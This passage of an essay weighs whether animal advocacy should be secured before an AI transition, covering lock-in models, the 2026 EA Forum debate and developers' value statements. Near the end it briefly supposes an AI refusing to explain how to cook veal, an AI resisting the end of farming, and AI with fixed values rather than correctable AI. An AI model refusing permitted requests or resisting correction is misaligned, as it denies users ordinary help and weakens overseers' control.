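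If values lock in at year 10, the 14-point gap lasts as long as the lock-in does. Without lock-in the gap fades, so the campaign helps the animals of the next few decades but makes almost no difference to those of the next millennium. The survival of narrowly passed American ballot measures suggests that the two rates could well be lower for laws than for attitudes, in which case the gap would last longer.

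Nobody knows when lock-in would come, if it comes at all. Suppose it has a constant chance *h* of happening each year from year 10. The campaign then keeps, on average, a fraction *h*/(*h* + *g* + *k*) of its 14 points. With *h* at 3% it keeps half, or 7 points, and with *h* at 1% it keeps a quarter.

AI could change the rates themselves. The table shows what happens if an AI transition begins at year 10, when the campaign ends, and multiplies one or both rates by ten until values lock in at year 20.

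| What happens from year 10 | Chance without the campaign | Chance with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values lock in at once | 17% | 31% | 14 points |
| Rates stay the same, lock-in at year 20 | 30% | 41% | 11 points |
| AI speeds up gains, lock-in at year 20 | 86% | 87% | 2 points |
| AI speeds up losses, lock-in at year 20 | 17% | 21% | 4 points |
| AI speeds up both, lock-in at year 20 | 64% | 65% | 1 point |

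The third row is the default view. If AI makes people far quicker to take up concern for animals, and nothing becomes permanent until ten years after that speed-up begins, an earlier campaign hardly matters. But if that gap were only one year, the chance without the campaign would be 32%, and the campaign would raise it by 11 to 12 percentage points.

In the last row, AI speeds up every kind of moral change, including backsliding. The early campaign is worth even less than in the default view, but animals still have about a one-in-three chance of ending up without protection. Speeding up moral change helps them only if gains speed up more than losses.

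Delaying lock-in helps about as much as advocacy here. With the rates unchanged and no campaign, moving lock-in from year 10 to year 20 raises the chance of strong concern from 17% to 30%, nearly as much as ten years of doubled advocacy would.

In the model, a society either has concern or lacks it, and lock-in preserves whatever the society as a whole believes at the time. But if a small group takes control, its members' views last instead, and a campaign that had changed millions of other people's minds might do nothing for animals.

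## Should concern for animals be secured before an AI transition?

Campaigning for animals before an AI transition matters most if values become fixed soon afterwards, and nobody knows whether they will. Advocates still have to decide how to spend this year's money. Some want to widen the moral circle before the transition. Others expect animals to do well without that effort, and still others doubt that anyone can predict how today's campaigns would affect a world so different from ours.

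### Widening the circle first

Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, made an early case for acting before an AI transition in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018). He compares widening the moral circle with AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI behave as its designers intend. Alignment may help humanity survive, but Anthis thinks survival is worth much less than people assume if the survivors mistreat weaker beings. He puts the expected value of the far future close to zero.

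He worries mainly about artificial minds that can suffer, which people might create in vast numbers as workers, test subjects or entertainment. He is less worried about biological animals, because he expects farming them to die out as inefficient and thinks powerful beings will probably care about elephants and chimpanzees, or whatever takes their place. He also accepts that the moral circle has grown and will probably keep growing. His case therefore doesn't require past moral progress to have been contingent, since someone who thinks slavery was bound to end could still fear that moral concern won't reach the strangest minds.

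Anthis argues against waiting until AI is safe to work on values, because there may be no later chance. Designers might fix an AI's values, for example, or humanity might send out colony ships too fast for new ideas to catch up with them. He adds that we can't make a deal with future people in which they look after values in return for our work on safety. He concedes that technical research is probably easier than changing society, and calls this the strongest argument against his position.

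Gregory Lewis, who had donated $1,000 on condition that the essay appeared, wasn't persuaded by it. He argued that AI designers who ignore animals might still build a system that learns better values than their own, and that designers who love animals might make some other disastrous mistake. He added that if the designers' views matter so much, campaigners should focus on them rather than the public, for example by setting up a petting zoo at the AI company DeepMind. Anthis thought this sort of outreach would cause a backlash.

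Anthis and Paez argued more fully in 2021 that widening the moral circle is a promising way to affect the far future. Some advocates have since turned to AI developers, as Lewis's argument would suggest. Aidan Kankyoku, a longtime animal activist, thinks how the transition goes will decide almost everything for animals, so campaigners should treat AI alignment as part of their job. Only two of about 70 AI ethics guidelines and policy documents explicitly mentioned animal welfare, according to a review cited by Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the research group Wild Animal Initiative.

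### Leaving it to abundance

In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) finds it far-fetched that campaigners today could change how a distant society uses its resources. His main objection, though, is that this wouldn't be particularly desirable even if they could, partly because rival campaigns cancel out. Suppose two equally skilled camps each spend $10 million and split the public evenly. If both double their spending, the split stays even and the extra $20 million has no effect.

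Baumann replies in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites. Nobody wants to minimize welfare, and the usual alternative to caring about animals is indifference. Anthis similarly reports that nobody he talks to says, "But I like to keep my moral circle small!" Both somewhat underrate the opposition. Pork producers have spent years fighting California's crate rules, even though they don't argue for a small moral circle. Christiano's argument seems weak as an objection to telling people that a pig's pain matters, but much stronger as an objection to campaigns that cost an industry money.

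Christiano does not predict that animals will do well. People who do expect it usually argue from abundance. *Animals will be ok if humans are ok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people already care about animals to some extent, and that 1% of extreme abundance is still extreme abundance. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times today's entire output. Baumann adds that even a little concern can help animals a lot, since stunning and basic welfare laws prevent a large part of the suffering on farms although most people don't care very much.

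A society that spends 1% of its wealth on animal sanctuaries could still harm animals with the other 99%, for example by spending 2% on better factory farms. The default view therefore needs a reason to expect animal farming to end, and the usual one is that something cheaper will replace it. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI and animal advocacy, sees no plausible future with both transformative AI and factory farms. He thinks either AI progress will stall or the world will become too strange for factory farms to persist. For example, a company that wanted to mine Venus would send robots, which don't eat meat.

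That argument is fairly convincing about Venus, but most people alive ten years after a transition began would have grown up before it and might keep their tastes. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates an 80% chance that cultivated meat becomes possible and a 70% chance that it then displaces factory farms, or 56% overall. A critic accepted the first figure but lowered the second to 40%, or 32% overall, partly because he thought the same AI would make ordinary meat cheaper too.

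### When nobody can predict the effect

Jim Buhler doubts that such estimates are reliable. In the discussion thread *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026), he says that many considerations could each reverse the answer, and that any forecast surely omits some of them. Even a forecaster who missed none would have to weigh them by gut feeling, which Buhler sees little reason to trust more than a coin toss. He concludes that nobody should set priorities by assuming either that AI that is good for humans will be good for animals or that it won't.

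Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West offer advocates more practical advice. The charity Anima International asked for advice on how advanced AI should affect its work, and in 2025 Vaintrob and West spent two or three days on a review, whose conclusions they consider tentative. They distinguish a fairly normal period from a later one transformed by AI. They would count an effect of advocacy as roughly zero in the later period unless advocates have a specific reason to expect it to last that long.

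They also reject the reply that the stakes are high enough to justify pursuing even a tiny chance of success. A campaign with a 0.1% chance of helping a trillion future animals may have about the same chance of harming them. If the two chances differed by a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected effect would be 100 million animals helped or harmed, but nobody can estimate such chances that precisely.

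Allowing for AI also lowers the estimated value of ordinary campaigns. A study of Anima International's work in Poland assumed that companies' welfare commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West made a rough allowance for AI, which cut the median to 9 years, though they call the calculation oversimplified. If relevance fades at a constant rate, it falls by about 2% a year with the longer median and 7% with the shorter one. Campaigns that take longer to help animals therefore lose more of their estimated value. A commitment that helps hens immediately keeps about a quarter of it, while a campaign that takes ten years to help any animal keeps about a seventh.

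They suggest, as a crude rule, ignoring benefits more than ten years away. Some projects deliver benefits well within that time. The Shrimp Welfare Project, for example, says it typically gets a stunner working six to eight months after signing an agreement.

One commenter thought zero was too low and listed six possible worlds in 2050. McDonald's cage-free egg policy would be irrelevant in three of them, because physical humans are gone, food has changed beyond recognition, or people no longer want McDonald's. It would still matter in the other three, where McDonald's survives radical change, AI turns out to be about as important as the internet, or general AI never arrives. The commenter saw no reason to treat these last three as negligible. One of the reviewers replied that companies already use a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to drop pledges, and that a world run by machines would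 give them a better one.

A policy can also survive the transition and make no difference. If everyone becomes rich enough to ignore the price of eggs, McDonald's might have gone cage-free by then without any campaign. Vaintrob and West seem right to demand a reason for expecting effects to last, but counting those effects as zero is hard to justify while there is a fair chance the transition comes late or changes less than they expect.

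### A week of argument in March 2026

From 23 to 29 March 2026, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good, debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (EA Forum, *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to *Best of*, the organizer's list of highlights, 18 posts were written for the week.

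The announcement had worded the statement slightly differently, with "probably" before "go well for animals", and defined "probably" as a 70% chance. This confused even careful voters such as Dickens, who had put the chance of a good outcome for animals at about 70% and so wondered whether he should vote in the exact middle.

The forum published the final vote as a picture of where people had placed themselves on a slider. Steven Rouk, a participant, saw a slight majority on the "disagree" side, with clusters around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree" and a large gap around "mostly agree".

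Kankyoku thought it about 70% likely that AGI would go well for animals if it went well for humans, and Eckerström Liedholm thought it about 30% likely. Tristan Katz said 20% and added that he wouldn't take such a bet. Buhler's vote of 0% was a refusal to guess rather than a prediction of harm, so an average of the votes would have mixed pessimists with people who had no forecast.

Kankyoku and Eckerström Liedholm both want developers to pay attention to animals. They disagree more about the probabilities than about what to do. Kankyoku says that a 30% chance of disaster is far too high to ignore, and that even 10% would be.

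#### Past technology and future food

The history participants cited was mostly about farming. Kevin Xia, Catherine Low and several others pointed out that new technology has made people richer while farmed animals have suffered more. Erich Grunewald replied in Tremlett's thread that people's values towards animals have improved over the same period, but that technology made cruel farming cheap faster than values could improve. He expects substitutes to overtake meat, because they can still get much tastier and cheaper while meat has little room left to do so.

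If he is right, the growth of factory farming reflects one stage of technology and doesn't predict what will happen in the next. The historical disagreement then becomes a technological one about whether substitutes will outcompete animal products.

In Tremlett's *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)* (2026), a live discussion on 26 March, Rethink Priorities researcher Hannah McKay listed several ways AGI could help animals. Secure people might care about more beings or have more money to give to animal causes. Technology might replace farms, institutions might improve, or an AI might conclude on its own that animals matter. In a separate post, she argued that AGI wouldn't automatically solve the problems facing cultivated meat, which would still need regulatory approval, political support and willing buyers.

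Forecasts can differ greatly depending on whether people count the routes to wider concern for animals or the hurdles in its way. If five independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67%. If there are three independent hurdles, each with a 60% chance of being cleared, the chance of clearing them all is 22%. The assumption of independence is wrong in both cases, since a powerful farm lobby could block several routes at once and a sudden change in public feeling could remove several hurdles.

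#### Wild animals

Most animals are wild, and replacing farms would not directly help them. Eckerström Liedholm thinks AGI may well make animal farming obsolete, but he sees no similar economic reason to relieve hunger, disease or parasites in nature. An AI with the values of an average person today would probably leave wild animals alone. Vaintrob and West also expect wild animals to matter more than farmed ones after a transition, because people would keep animals mostly for sentimental reasons.

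Humans might also take wildlife to other planets. A forum user called Jo_ thinks AGI that is friendly to humans would be good for animals in most scenarios but bad on average, because it carries a small risk of spreading wild animals' suffering on an enormous scale. For example, a 95% chance of a gain of 1 and a 5% chance of a loss of 100 average out to a loss of about 4, even though a gain is much more likely. Someone with this view could vote "agree" and still want to prevent such AGI.

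This dispute depends partly on whether wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, which nobody knows. The history of abolition and women's suffrage offers little guidance, because those movements asked people to stop enslaving others or to let women vote. Helping wild animals would mean interfering in nature on a scale that no past movement has proposed.

#### What counts as going well

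Eckerström Liedholm counts AGI as going well for humans if they end up no worse off than they are now. He counts it as going well for animals only if their good experiences outweigh their bad ones, and by a clearly better ratio than today's. His 30% is partly a result of these definitions, since a mediocre future can count as going well for humans but not for animals.

Lee Wall, who took part in the live discussion, used a stricter standard for AGI going well for humans, which excludes futures where present values become permanent or a few people seize power. Suppose 100 possible futures meet Eckerström Liedholm's standard for humans, and 30 of them are also good for animals. If Wall's standard excludes 50 of the 70 that are bad for animals and none of the 30 that are good, then 30 of the remaining 50, or 60%, are good for animals. Two people could therefore expect the same futures but report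 30% and 60% because they use different standards for humans.

Peter Wildeford separates two more questions. The first is whether the work that makes AGI go well for humans would also help animals. He doubts it, because AI may just learn the values of people in 2025. The second is whether animals are likely to do well if we learn that humans have. He is more optimistic here, because a good outcome for humans would probably mean there had been rapid growth and invention, which makes factory farming less likely. Advocates deciding whether ordinary AI safety work is enough need to answer the first question, and the more optimistic answer to the second doesn't help them do that.

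### Pledges and laws

Corporate pledges look unlikely to last. They depend on the company surviving, campaigners watching it, and people still buying what it sells. Some firms have dropped their pledges even without an AI transition. The reason to seek pledges is that they get hens out of cages in the next few years, which is a good reason if the campaigns are as cheap and quick as their supporters think.

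Laws have a better record of lasting. But the American ballot measures that survived for a century did so largely because people lost interest in them, while courts and legislatures kept working much as before. An AI transition could bring every law back into question at once, although Vaintrob and West think parts of American law are unusually likely to survive it.

Deadlines matter a lot if AI may arrive soon. In March 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 50% chance that a general AI system would exist by 2032, according to Eckerström Liedholm. Europe's draft cage ban could let existing egg farms keep their cages until 2040. If the 9-year median also applied to laws, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that the ban still mattered by then. Campaigners who accept that figure should accept a somewhat less strict ban in return for an earlier deadline.

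A law's wording also affects how long it stays relevant. A rule setting the square centimetres per hen has no effect once nobody keeps hens, whereas a general statement that animals' interests count could apply to whatever animals people keep in 2060. So far, however, such general statements have done little to stop profitable practices.

### What AI developers write down

Anthropic publishes a "constitution" describing how its model Claude should think and behave. In early 2026 the company added "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" to a list of values for Claude to weigh. Claude's score on AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat animals in their answers, rose considerably between versions 4.5 and 4.6. Kankyoku at first thought the new line might be responsible. After further research, he now thinks the more likely cause is Anthropic's general approach of training Claude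 to have values, whereas most other developers aim for an obedient tool.

Anthropic has since released newer models, so any lasting effect depends on whether such wording carries over. It could if developers copy their principles from one model to the next, or use older models to produce training material for newer ones. Vaintrob and West think changes are more likely to last if they do little harm to the developer's business. A model that refused to explain how to cook veal would annoy customers, and its developer would probably undo the change. A new training method might also make the document irrelevant, and competition might favour AI that gives animals less weight.

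Badly chosen wording could do harm if it lasted. An AI told to reduce the suffering of farmed animals might resist the end of farming, since it would then have no animals to help. The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which sounds friendly to animals, opposes genetic changes that threaten a being's integrity. An AI that permanently enforced this rule might forbid people to engineer animals that feel less pain.

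Eckerström Liedholm worries about the opposite mistake, namely that an AI simply adding up the welfare of every sentient creature might give humans almost no weight next to the ocean's vast numbers of copepods, which are tiny crustaceans. He prefers open-ended wording like Anthropic's, and advises working with AI companies rather than flooding the internet with material meant to influence their models.

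Beth Barnes of METR, an organization that evaluates AI, raised a political objection with Kankyoku. If developers include one group's cause, every other lobby will ask for the same treatment, and farming interests have far more power than animal charities. This is a serious problem for narrow demands, but less so for a phrase about all sentient beings, which developers can defend as a general principle.

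Some people would prefer AI that accepts correction to AI with fixed values, even good ones. In the live discussion, Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering suggested that fixed values might be better for animals. He thought most people giving orders to an obedient AI wouldn't care much about animals, whereas people at Anthropic seem unusually sympathetic to them. Tremlett answered that, in the long run, he was more confident in AI that accepts correction, because our present values are probably wrong and he wants time to improve them. If developers build AI that simply obeys, a sentence about animals in its principles may matter much less than who controls it.

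A general sentence about animals still seems worth including, because developers can add it within months with very little effort and it might last. But there is no good evidence yet that it changes what models do on long tasks where nobody mentions animals, such as choosing suppliers for a supermarket.

### People and money

Advocates can avoid relying on one forecast by recruiting people, saving money and making contacts that they can use later. Baumann likes moral advocacy because people who care about suffering can respond to whatever happens, so nobody has to predict which technology will matter. His argument depends on better values leading to better actions, and he admits that this can fail. Many animal rights advocates, for instance, support preserving wilderness, which may be bad for wild animals if their lives are mostly suffering.

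Dickens thinks much of this capacity would lose its value once AGI arrives, because AGI would be a better campaigner and policy expert than any person. On this view, it makes little sense to train campaigners for the period after AGI. Money might keep its value longer, and one commenter on the 2025 review suggested that animal doners who expect AGI within ten years should invest now and give later, when they can see what is needed. But this plan depends on property rights surviving the transition, and a donation in 2036 would not help hens that are in cages today.

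Contacts at AI companies and in government seem the best investment of this kind, because advocates can use them before and during a transition without a mass movement. Vaintrob and West advise against trying to build a mass movement around AI and animals, and building one would take years that may not be available.

### Rules that would keep farming going

Vaintrob and West's favourite idea is to watch for decisions that could accidentally make farming permanent. American law already requires the Department of Agriculture to buy some surplus farm products. If an AI enforced that kind of rule forever, farmers might go on raising animals that nobody wanted to eat. Vaintrob and West didn't find a concrete opportunity to prevent such a rule, though they had little time to look.

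Some rules of this kind exist. In 2014, Missouri's voters added a right to farm to the state constitution by about a quarter of a percentage point. Several other states have banned cultivated meat. These rules might not survive a transition, but they make it harder for substitutes to become established beforehand.

People who give very different answers to the main question could agree to oppose bans on cultivated meat. Those who trust the default view expect substitutes to end factory farming, so they need substitutes to be legal. Those who think the future is unpredictable have reason to avoid decisions that are hard to reverse. Anthis objects to the general argument for keeping options open, because doing so helps only if future people choose well. His objection has less force here, because repealing a ban on cultivated meat lets people stop farming animals without forcing them to, and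 it takes away no option that animals would benefit from.

The bans in Indiana and Texas expire in 2027, so advocates there need only prevent a renewal, which is usually easier than winning a repeal. They would know within months whether they had succeeded.
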